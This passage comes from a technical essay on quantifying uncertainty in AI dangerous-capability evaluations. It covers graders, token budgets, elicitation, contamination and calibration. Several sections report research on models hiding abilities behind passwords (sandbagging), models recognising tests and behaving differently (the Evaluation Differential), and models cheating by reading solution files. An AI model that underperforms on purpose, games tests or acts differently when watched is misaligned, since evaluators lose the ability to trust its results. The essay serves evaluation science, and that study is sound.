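The model also predicted that using three prompts and three graders, instead of one of each, would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the one-prompt, one-grader design. An evaluator with a fixed budget could use fewer items and more graders, but that would reduce the standard error by only 9%.

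Collecting more items under one configuration can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the true value. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With 2,000 comparisons, a single grader and a single prompt, naive 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the average for that grader and prompt instead of the average the evaluator wanted.

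The 43.8% is specific to this benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test graded with an answer key rather than by a model, differences between items made up about 80% of the variance. The invented evaluation is presumably closer to MMLU because a program grades it. The shares also depend on which variants the evaluator includes. One of Messing's MMLU prompts omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before giving one. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the task. Including it and counting the truncated answers as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

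Adding graders need not raise the cost of an evaluation. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns graders to answers in rotation, so that each grades an equal share and their average differences in strictness cancel. With five grading calls per question on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, rotation reduced the variance by 27–40% compared with picking graders at random. When a single grader scored every answer, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in just over half of the trials.

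These methods measure reliability, the degree to which results would agree under another choice of grader or prompt. They cannot show whether the graders are right. If three graders all wrongly believe that a protocol would work, they agree with each other, so the grader term is zero. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about their panel, whose shared errors become part of the quantity it estimates. To detect such an error, an evaluator needs answers of known quality or expert human graders.

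### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy beyond it

Whether the task term belongs in the budget depends on the quantity being measured. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is the model's success rate on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is its success rate over the wider population of similar questions. The two can have the same best estimate but very different uncertainties.

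For benchmark accuracy the tasks are fixed, so the task term disappears. The invented evaluation would have a standard uncertainty of 2.6 points with the scaffold term and 1.5 points without it. For generalized accuracy, the figures are 4.4 and 3.8 points. Without the scaffold term, the naive 2.2 points is therefore too large for benchmark accuracy and too small for generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, states that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

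The invented measurand covers the whole class of tasks from which the 100 came, so it is a generalized accuracy. This seems the right choice for most dangerous capabilities, because a real attacker will face networks that are not in the test. Published error bars often leave out variation between tasks. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, for example, reports intervals that reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. These intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none remain separate once Messing includes variation between tasks and scaffolds. Messing recommends treating intervals based on reruns alone as lower bounds on uncertainty.

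Even the larger figure depends on the test tasks being a random sample from the population, which they rarely are, because people build the tasks they know how to build. The task term measures only the variation from random sampling, so it would not show, for example, that a test contained no well-defended networks.

Keller and colleagues used generalised linear mixed models, which add random effects to a regression suited to pass-or-fail data, to analyse results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. With extra assumptions, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did. They also separated variation between questions from variation between runs. Two sets of reasoning problems had the same average score, about 83%, but different sources of variation. Results on questions about tables of data were consistent from run to run but differed more between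 questions. Results on questions about whether arguments were logically valid differed more between runs and less between questions. An evaluator should therefore spend money on new questions for the tables and on extra runs for the arguments.

### Small samples and HiBayES

An evaluator may also need results for parts of a test, which can be very small. A single attempt at a long task can cost hundreds of dollars, so there may be few results to analyze. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) give 20 to 30 results per group as the usual minimum for conventional methods, and their HiBayES software is for evaluations with fewer.

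HiBayES fits a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which runs belong to tasks, tasks to subject areas and subject areas to the whole evaluation. It gives each group its own success rate but treats these rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the data. This approach, called partial pooling, pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly when the group has little data. If only six of the invented tasks had involved a rare technique and the AI model had failed them all, the estimated success rate for that technique would be low but above zero, with a wide interval.

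The output is a probability distribution for the success rate. Luettgau and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical threshold of 25% correct answers. Comparing single scores with this threshold would label a model that scored 24.9% harmless and one that scored 25.1% dangerous, although hardly anyone would judge them so differently. With a distribution, the evaluator can instead give the probability that a model's true rate exceeds 25%.

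Luettgau and colleagues compared two statistical models on the GAIA tasks: an ordinary binomial model and a beta-binomial one, which lets the success probability vary more widely from task to task. The beta-binomial model fitted the all-or-nothing results better, and they recommend it for tests in which AI models use tools.

Two choices in such a model affect a safety result, and the first is how to weight groups. In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions and 47% on 1,257 coding questions. Weighting every question equally gives an overall score of about 78%. HiBayES put overall performance halfway between the two subjects, which Luettgau and colleagues consider intuitive. That estimate is right only if the measurand gives the two subjects equal weight.

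The other choice is the prior, the distribution that the evaluator assumes before seeing the data. Critics object that priors are subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior is at least explicit, so others can dispute it. JCGM's Type B evaluations rest on judgement in much the same way. A particular worry for dangerous capabilities is that a prior based on earlier models would lower the estimate for an unusually capable new model, most strongly when data are scarce. An evaluator could check for this by repeating the analysis with a weaker prior.

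### Deciding when to stop

A fixed number of runs per task wastes money on tasks whose results are already clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a program from AISI that decides during an evaluation when to stop sampling. It tracks a credible interval for each task and each group of tasks, which is the range that contains the success rate with a stated probability (97% by default). It stops sampling when the interval is narrower than a chosen width or has stopped shrinking. In a trial with about 200 questions and ten repetitions of each, optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, depending on the type of score and the level of performance. The scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

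These savings would probably be smaller for the invented evaluation, which has only five repetitions to cut. Pilditch's trial used a target width of 5 points. With a between-task standard deviation of 35 points, reaching that width would take more than 900 tasks, even with unlimited runs on each. With 100 tasks, optstop could therefore stop only because the interval was no longer shrinking. Further runs would no longer help at that point, but the result could still be imprecise.

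Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, since one success in a hundred attempts may be the finding that matters. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. The invented model's 6% success rate on chains of exploits is too high to trigger this safeguard. The order of tasks must also be random, or a test that starts with easy tasks may stop before it reaches the hard ones. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests trying the program on finished evaluations first, then running it alongside a full evaluation to report what it would have saved, and only then allowing it to stop any testing.

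A narrow interval can be inaccurate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The interval also does not include variation from scaffolds or graders that the evaluator never varied. In the invented evaluation, the runs that optstop saved would be more useful on new tasks or a third scaffold.

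## Biases that can be measured and corrected

The standard uncertainty of 4.4 points describes how much the invented score would vary if someone repeated the evaluation with other tasks, other runs and similar scaffolds. The 10-million-token limit, the grading program and the published vulnerabilities the model saw in training would be the same in every repetition, so the 4.4 points don't include any error they cause. An evaluator can estimate the error from one of these conditions with a control experiment, which changes that condition, holds the others fixed and measures how far the score moves. The evaluator then uses the shift to correct the score and adds the correction's uncertainty to the budget.

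A control experiment is more precise if both conditions use the same tasks. Success rates across the invented tasks have a standard deviation of 35 points, but each task's difficulty affects both conditions, so it largely cancels out in the comparison.

### Computing budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., AISI, 2026) measures how scores change with the number of tokens a model may use. The study tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model made five independent attempts at every task in each of two conditions, with the same simple scaffold and limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier part so that the model could keep working. The model could submit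 up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other it received only an acknowledgement.

The analysis needs only one set of long runs. For each attempt i, McFadyen and colleagues recorded κᵢ, the number of tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The score at a budget of t tokens is the share of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t, which gives a curve covering every budget up to the limit. They compared the score at their own limit with the score at the largest budget that published evaluations typically use.

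| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Mean gain across models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
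| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gain depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The table leaves out most of this improvement because typical budgets for those benchmarks are already large. An evaluator therefore cannot borrow a published correction and has to measure the gain from the budget actually used. Readers often cannot tell what that budget was, since 42 of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for earlier results on these benchmarks gave no token limit.

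Scores also depend on how a model spends its tokens. Splitting the same total over ten separate attempts, and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Testing with feedback seems more realistic for network intrusion, since an attacker usually finds out whether an exploit worked. It would be harder to justify for a biological protocol that nobody has tried in a laboratory.

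For cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's earlier runs on 71 short hacking tasks, limited to 50 million tokens, and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, limited to 100 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so 500 runs would cost around $5,000.

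In the invented evaluation, the evaluator lets the 310 failed runs continue from 10 million to 50 million tokens. By 25 million, 15 of them have succeeded, which raises the score from 38% to 41%. By 50 million, 25 have succeeded and the score is 43%, so the correction is +5 points. The 25 successes come from ten tasks, two or three from each. With tasks treated as the independent units, as in the calculation of random variation, the correction has a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points.

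The measurand allows 100 million tokens, however, and the curve has not levelled off at 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining slope as

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the score in points and cap is the largest budget tried. The result is the gain per tenfold increase in budget, and they call anything below 1 point weak growth. The invented curve gained 2 points over its last doubling, so g is 2/0.301, or 6.6. All ten models on AISI's short hacking tasks were also above 1 at the limit, as were all six on TerminalBench and three of five on The Last Ones.

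If a score is still rising when the token budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on the score at a larger budget, because an attempt that succeeds within 50 million tokens also counts as a success at 100 million. In the invented example, the evaluator stopped 285 runs before they succeeded, and we can't tell from the data how many would have succeeded later. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. AISI encountered it when testing Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose performance on simulated networks was still improving at 100 million tokens.

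Extending the curve gives an estimate but not a bound. If the next doubling adds as much as the last, the invented score rises by another 2 points. The evaluator allows for a rise of between 0 points, if the curve levels off at once, and 4 points, if the slope doubles. The 4-point limit is a judgement, and real curves can steepen abruptly. For example, no model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a curve of completed attacks that ended at 20 million would have been flat at zero.

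A flat curve is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it may mean that more tokens do not help, that the scaffold handles long attempts badly, or that the model has begun to repeat itself. McFadyen and colleagues found that on three of the five main benchmarks, more than 90% of unsolved attempts ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers. A better scaffold might have broken the loop, so they describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

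Corrections also go out of date quickly. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which here means the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and that of the most capable models from about 2 hours to 14 hours. A correction measured on last year's model would probably be too small for this year's.

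### Elicitation

Tokens are only one part of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats the other parts as a series of experiments, and cites research in which such techniques improved performance by about as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

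Under the protocol, the researcher establishes a baseline, decides in advance how to analyse the results and runs a pilot study. The baseline is the control condition. A new scaffold's 45% success rate, for example, means little until the researcher has run a plain scaffold on the same tasks with the same model. The pilot should expose gross failures, such as a tool that never responds or a model that misreads the required format, and these need fixing before any finer comparison. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a large discrepancy may mean that the host is serving a degraded copy of the model.

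Researchers then try the available techniques. AISI lists prompts that encourage planning or step-by-step reasoning, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several responses, scaffolds that let the model revise its work, and groups of models that criticise each other. Researchers report failures as well as successes, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. They also consider which techniques a particular attacker could use, since attackers differ in skill and computing resources.

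AISI requires researchers to avoid data leakage, such as tuning a scaffold on the tasks that produce the final score, which can inflate that score. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good scaffolds, with one run each on 50 tasks. The run-to-run standard deviation in the invented evaluation is 34 points, so each scaffold's score has a standard deviation of 34/√50, or 4.8 points, from chance alone. The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations, or seven points, above the true value. The evaluator could detect this error only by running the winning scaffold on new tasks.

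Holding out tasks removes that error but leaves a smaller final sample. The International Network suggests holding out 20–30% of tasks. At that split, the invented evaluation would need between 230 and 400 tuning tasks in addition to its 100 final ones. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, however, and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. A few dozen tuning tasks might be enough if the evaluator is choosing between a handful of scaffolds.

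All of this measures the gain from techniques that the evaluator tried. The elicitation shortfall, the gap between the performance obtained and the performance the measurand refers to, also depends on techniques that nobody tried. In *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper, researchers studied this gap by training models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password, then testing which methods could bring out those abilities without it. Because the researchers knew what each model could do, the models served as a kind of reference standard for measuring how much each method missed. Fine-tuning worked best. On models protected with a stronger technique called circuit-breaking, only fine-tuning and training against refusals recovered the hidden abilities. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible and a combination of prompting methods otherwise.

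The evaluator in the invented example did not fine-tune the model. Ten of the 500 runs ended in a refusal, so training away the refusals could directly add at most 2 points. The criminal group in the measurand also has three months to improve its scaffold, for which the evaluator allows up to 4 more points. The unresolved range for untried elicitation is therefore 0 to +6 points. The upper end is the least well-supported number in the example, and it could be far too small, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 scored 29 points higher with one scaffold than with another. A model that deliberately hid its ability could widen the gap further, and evaluators could not reliably detect this from transcripts.

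### Graders

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. It can fail a run that succeeded, or pass a run that did not. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it passes a true success, and its specificity, q₀, is the probability that it fails a true failure. If θ is the true success rate, the grader passes a share q₁ of the true successes and a share 1 − q₀ of the true failures. The pass rate that the evaluator can expect to observe is therefore

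p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models. In the control experiment, people label a sample of the graded answers.

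In the invented evaluation, experts read runs in random order until they have 100 true successes and 100 true failures. The grading program passed 94 of the successes and 2 of the failures, so its sensitivity is 0.94 and its specificity is 0.98. The corrected rate is (0.38 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.94 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.36/0.92, or 39.1%, about 1 percentage point above the uncorrected 38%.

When the true success rate is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), false passes outnumber false failures and the recorded rate is too high; above that threshold, the recorded rate is too low. The threshold is 25% for the invented grader. Correcting for its errors therefore raises the model's success rate on single-weakness tasks from 70% to 74% and lowers its rate on chains of exploits from 6% to 4%. About a third of the recorded successes on chains would be false. A specificity of 0.98 may be too low for evaluating a severe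 capability that a model shows only occasionally.

Lee and colleagues also derive the variance of the corrected rate:

u² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of graded runs and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. The first term covers the test runs, and for the invented evaluation the larger figure of 4.4 points already replaces it. The other two terms come from the labelled sample and give a standard uncertainty of 1.4 points. The correction is smaller than its own uncertainty, so the experts' work has mainly shown that grader error is small. They would have to label four times as many runs to halve the 1.4 points.

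The formula fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 or less, because the grader then does no better than guessing and the denominator is zero or negative. If the sum is just above 1, the small denominator magnifies every other uncertainty. The formula can also return an impossible rate. If the invented grader had passed 1% of runs, the corrected rate would be −1.1%. Lee and colleagues set such negative values to zero, but it is better to conclude that the grader cannot detect success rates that low.

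A less visible failure occurs when q₀ and q₁ differ between the labelled sample and the test. An evaluator who measures them on an older model's answers assumes that the grader judges the new model's answers equally well. Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays unbiased when only the share of successes differs. Prediction-powered inference, an alternative that the International Network suggests, can become biased in that case, although it often has a lower variance.

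There is evidence against that assumption when the grader is a language model. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) analysed comparisons on MT-Bench in which GPT-4 chose the better of two answers. They estimated that GPT-4 favoured models from its own developer by 0.41 on a logistic scale, enough to turn an even contest into a 60–40 one, but gave no interval for this estimate. GPT-4 also favoured longer answers. They estimated a preference for the answer in second position too, but the interval includes zero. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the practical remedy is to label a fresh sample of answers from the model under test.

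The formula also treats the human labels as the truth, so the correction carries the experts' own mistakes into the score.

### Contamination and faulty tasks

A contaminated score is too high because the model saw the answer, or something close to it, in training. Evaluators can control for this with new tasks, but what these control for depends on how they differ from the old ones. Angulo and colleagues distinguish four routes to contamination by what the model saw in training: the task itself, the material used to write the task, the later event that settled the answer, or many other tasks built on the same pattern. Keeping the task private blocks the first route. Basing it on a vulnerability that nobody had published when the model's training data ended blocks the second and third. The fourth remains open because a new task may still follow a familiar pattern.

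To test whether a model relies on familiar patterns, Angulo and colleagues recommend changing details that should not matter, such as names and numbers, and comparing scores on the original and altered versions. The evaluator has to choose the changes before scoring, because otherwise it would be easy to keep only those that make a difference. Angulo and colleagues treat a larger drop in score than chance would explain as evidence, but not proof, that the model relied on the pattern.

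New tasks also have to be as hard as the old ones, or the difference in scores will reflect difficulty as well as contamination. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) shows that matching tasks well can take a lot of work and may still settle little. The audit started from earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In that work, models could often name the file containing the bug from the problem description alone. They did this less well on problems from outside the benchmark, which suggested that they remembered the benchmark. But the earlier work gave no uncertainty interval, and the benchmark's problems might simply have clearer descriptions.

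Yang and colleagues paired each of 199 benchmark problems with another bug fix from the same software project. The two fixes had to be within a year of each other and similar in the length of their descriptions and the number of files changed. They finished the matching before looking at any model's answers. They then dropped the 98 pairs in which either description named the file, and one more pair in which both fixes concerned the same bug.

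On the remaining 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 included the right file among its three guesses for 71% of benchmark problems and 61% of the matched ones, a gap of 10 points (95% interval −3 to +23). For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the gap was 7 points (−7 to +21). Both results are compatible with either no contamination or a great deal of it. The matched problems were also public, so the models may have seen them in training, in which case the gap would understate the effect of contamination. Narrowing the interval for GPT-4.1 to ±2 points would take more than 4,000 such pairs.

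A second test asked the models to reproduce the code of the accepted fix. An automatic scorer counted an answer as a reproduction if it exactly matched a distinctive line of the fix, which happened in 3 of 168 answers. Before drawing any conclusion, Yang and colleagues required evidence that the scorer could detect reproductions. Two of them read a sample of the answers and agreed that two from DeepSeek and three from GPT-4.1 reproduced the fix. The scorer had detected neither of the DeepSeek reproductions and only one of the three from GPT-4.1, and both DeepSeek answers it flagged were false alarms. The 95% interval for its sensitivity was 0 to 84% for DeepSeek and 1% to 91% for GPT-4.1.

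Yang and colleagues concluded that the scorer had failed its validation and left their hypotheses about reproduction unresolved. They were right, because the correction formula for graders can't give a usable estimate when sensitivity could be close to zero. Without the validation, 3 hits in 168 would have looked like good evidence that models rarely reproduce fixes from memory. The plan's one weakness was that it set no minimum sensitivity in advance. That did not matter for a scorer this poor, but a borderline result would have let them decide what counted as passing after seeing the data.

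The audit also checked how answers could have reached the models in nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. For each set-up, Yang and colleagues considered three routes: exposure in training, retrieval during the test and leakage through the test software. They did not find enough evidence to rule out a route in any of the 27 cases, and they confirmed leakage through the test software in four. When evidence was missing, they marked the route "unknown" rather than "closed".

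Using new tasks does not stop a model from finding answers during a run if the solution is in a file it can open, so this problem needs a different control. Angulo and colleagues describe version histories that contain the finished fix and configuration files that contain solutions. They recommend reviewing the transcripts of each evaluation, since a benchmark's designers cannot certify what will happen when someone else runs it. The evaluator must then decide whether to count a run in which the model cheated as a failure or exclude it from the sample.

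Faulty tasks bias scores downward. The simplest audit is to run a known solution to each task and confirm that the grader passes it. McFadyen and colleagues left out 3 of TerminalBench's 89 tasks because the test software did not reliably return a score. Transcripts of failed runs can reveal subtler faults, such as instructions that a competent person would also misread.

In the invented evaluation, 20 of the 100 tasks use vulnerabilities that were public before the model's training data ended. The evaluator builds a new counterpart for each, with the same kind of weakness and the same number of steps, and runs the model five times on each task. The model averages 10 points higher on the old tasks than on their new counterparts. The old tasks are a fifth of the test, so the correction to the overall score is −2 points. The differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 30 points, so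 the standard uncertainty of the average gap is 30/√20, or 6.7 points. The standard uncertainty of the correction is a fifth of that, or 1.3 points.

The gap is only 1.5 times its standard uncertainty, like the one Yang and colleagues found for GPT-4.1. The evaluator applies the correction because contamination is plausible for these 20 tasks and could hardly have lowered their scores. But the correction also moves the result away from the threshold, which suits the developer, so a regulator could reasonably ask to see the uncorrected result, 44%.

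Known solutions pass on all 100 invented tasks, and a review of the transcripts of all 215 successful runs finds no cheating, so both corrections are zero. The true rate of cheating among successful runs could still be as high as about 1.4%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, cheating would account for only 0.6 points of the score, provided that the reviewers would have recognised it.

### The corrected value

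| Source | Control experiment | Correction (points) | Standard uncertainty (points) | Still unresolved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Failed runs continued to 50 million tokens | +5 | 1.5 | 0 to +4 |
| Grader | Experts labelled 200 runs | +1 | 1.4 | |
| Contamination | 20 matched new tasks | −2 | 1.3 | |
| Untried elicitation | None | | | 0 to +6 |

The corrected success rate is 38 + 5 + 1 − 2 = 42%. The sum excludes the last column because no experiment has shown where the true values lie within its ranges. Adjusting the estimate by the midpoint of each range would treat a guess as a measurement.

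Adding the corrections is an approximation because it assumes that no correction depends on the others. The grader correction breaks this assumption because it depends on the pass rate, which the others change. Applying the other two corrections first gives a pass rate of 41%, and the formula then gives (0.41 + 0.98 − 1)/0.92, or 42.4%. Dividing by 0.92 also increases the 4.4 points of random variation by about 9%. These discrepancies are small compared with the uncertainties in the table, so simple addition is good enough here, though it would not be for a poor grader.

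The two unresolved ranges may interact more strongly. A better scaffold might solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, in which case part of the +4 and part of the +6 are the same gain. It might instead keep a model working productively for longer, so that a larger budget adds more than it did with the old scaffold. The evaluator could test this by running an old and a new scaffold at both 10 and 50 million tokens and comparing the gains from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used a single scaffold, so their curves don't allow this comparison.

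## How an AI model differs from an object with a fixed response

Each correction in the invented evaluation applies a finding from one situation to another. For example, the experts measured the grading program's errors on 200 runs, and the evaluator assumed the same error rates for all 500. Laboratories rely on similar assumptions when they calibrate an instrument. They measure reference objects whose values they know, work out how the readings relate to those values, and use that to interpret readings from other objects.

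Calibration depends on four conditions. Results for the same input must always come from the same distribution. The results must change smoothly as conditions change, so that a laboratory can interpolate between the conditions it tried. Reference objects must respond to the instrument as the objects of interest do. The object must not react to being measured, or must react by an amount that the laboratory can calculate. A steel gauge meets all four conditions closely enough that JCGM could turn a rough bound on temperature into a bound on length. Language models give fairly repeatable results, but there is evidence that they fail each of the other three conditions.

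### Repeated inputs

Random variation does not prevent calibration as long as its distribution stays the same. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied how 37 open models respond to signs that they are being tested. To check their software, they ran 120 harmless prompts more than once with identical text. The results differed between runs by 0.14 percentage points on average and by 0.83 at most, which is one prompt in 120. The check was easy to pass because a model that complies with nearly every harmless request has little room to vary.

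Bjarnason and colleagues ran software tasks, which are a harder case. Overall scores varied between identical repetitions by about as much as the run term in the invented evaluation, which assumes that each task has a fixed probability of success. This similarity gives no reason to think that the models' success probabilities drifted, at least for one version of a model on one host.

### Small changes in conditions

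Steel lengthens by nearly the same fraction for each degree of warming, so a laboratory can measure the effect at two temperatures and predict it at a third. Prompt wording has no comparable scale for predicting how an AI model will respond. Nayan and colleagues asked 36 models a set of questions about whether they were being tested or in real use, then repeated the questions in neutral paraphrases. Accuracy fell significantly for 13 models, and the same paraphrasing shifted different models in opposite directions. Adding a line saying the model was being tested made 21 of 35 models worse at distinguishing tests from real use and 14 better.

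On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, describing the situation as hypothetical raised one model's compliance rate by 30 points. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a change in wording will affect two models the same way, since it may even have opposite effects on them.

Conditions can also interact. *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, by the former CERN physicist Seryakov, describes an experiment on whether a model's betting in poker depends on its opponent's name. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, held a weak hand in the first round of a two-player game and had to fold, call or raise. It was told nothing about its opponent except the name. Seryakov ran the model 400 times for each of ten common American first names and 1,000 times with no name, at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.

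He had begun with one male and one female name, found a significant difference and concluded that the model was sexist. With ten names, the pattern no longer followed sex. The model played more aggressively against Charlotte and less aggressively against Emma. Names still affected the model's betting at the other temperature, but the biases involved different names and some changed direction. Any claim about which names had an effect was therefore true only at one temperature.

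To see why this matters for a budget, write the probability of a raise against name i at temperature T as

p(i, T) = m(T) + bᵢ(T),

where m is the probability with no name and bᵢ is the bias due to the name. Evaluators often think of temperature as a control on noise. If it affected only the noise and the general level of aggression, bᵢ would be the same at both temperatures, and a correction measured at one would work at the other. In Seryakov's results it was not the same. Averaging over the two temperatures would not help either, because biases of opposite sign would cancel and make the name look harmless.

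The experiment is suggestive but not conclusive. With 400 runs per name, the standard uncertainty is up to 3.0 points for the bias and up to 4.2 points for the change in bias between temperatures. About one of 20 comparisons with the baseline would exceed two standard uncertainties by chance. A name's bias may be significant at one temperature and not at the other without having changed, so comparing the two temperatures directly for each name is a better test. These results also come from a single small model, although Seryakov reports name effects in another model.

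Seryakov advises looking for settings that should not matter, varying them, and either adding the resulting spread to the uncertainty or limiting the conclusion to the settings tried. He calls this "an art" because the mathematics does not determine which settings to vary. In the invented evaluation, the token correction of +5 points comes from one scaffold at one temperature. The correction could be different at another temperature, and the data would not show this.

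### Reference models

Chemists use the term *commutability* for the requirement that a reference object respond like the thing measured. IUPAC defines the *commutability of a reference material* by comparing two measurement procedures. The relation between their results on the reference material must agree closely with the relation between their results on other specified materials, usually routine samples. Miller, Keller and colleagues, in *Recommendations for Setting a Criterion for Assessing Commutability*, apply this to medical laboratories, where a calibrator must be commutable with patients' samples to be suitable for use. A reference material that fails this requirement can give a wrong calibration even if its value is known perfectly.

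The password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* may be limited as reference objects because they learned to hide their abilities through one particular kind of training. A model that came to underperform in some other way might respond differently to fine-tuning, and experiments on locked models alone can't show whether it would.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a reference model for studying whether an AI model recognises that it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional company whose models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they recognise a test. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning. The sign then marked the runs in which the model had recognised a test, even when its reasoning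 didn't mention one.

Donnelly and colleagues used the label to check three families of methods that look for recognition in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The methods were ten linear probes (simple classifiers), 22 readouts that translate activations into likely words, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. They built all of them on the original Qwen model and applied them to the altered one, where none recovered the label reliably.

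The problem may instead be the label. When a system prompt identified the altered model as one of the fictional company's, the model produced the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 0.2% of runs on simulated workplace scenarios. The original model had mentioned being evaluated in 13.5% of its runs on those scenarios. The altered model seems to flag exam questions and miss staged situations, which are closer to what a dangerous-capability evaluation uses. The label did respond to direct information: telling the model that it was under evaluation raised the rate on HarmBench from 5% to 94%. In either case, an evaluator could not use this model to certify a detector for a different model.

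### The Evaluation Differential

The remaining condition is that the object does not react to being measured. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a quantity for the size of such a reaction. Let x be a task and c its context, which includes the system prompt, the tools and any formatting that makes the task look like a test. Let p(x, c) be the model's expected score. The evaluator specifies two collections of contexts, one test-like and one resembling real use, and averages p over each to get P_T and P_D. The Evaluation Differential is

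ED = P_T − P_D.

A model that sandbagged on tests would have a negative ED for capability, and a model that found answer keys only on tests would have a positive one. The definition does not require the model to be aware of anything. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a similar effect that does not involve test recognition. In work by AISI on sycophancy, results differed by 24 points depending on whether the user's prompt was phrased as a question.

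Each measured property has its own ED, so a model could refuse more often in tests and still solve permitted tasks at the same rate. The grader must also score both contexts by the same standard, or a change in grading will look like a change in the model. When Nayan and colleagues compared framings on HarmBench, they found 21 significant effects out of 140 with a language-model judge, but one with a keyword search.

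A zero ED is not always reassuring either, because the ED is an average over tasks. If test-like contexts raised the score by 20 points on half the tasks and lowered it by 20 points on the rest, the overall ED would be zero.

### What an averaged score leaves open

Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average over both kinds of context cannot identify ED. Suppose that an evaluation draws half of its contexts from each kind and reports only the mean score. One model always succeeds in test-like contexts and always fails in real use. Another succeeds half of the time everywhere. Their mean scores are

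½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ and ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½.

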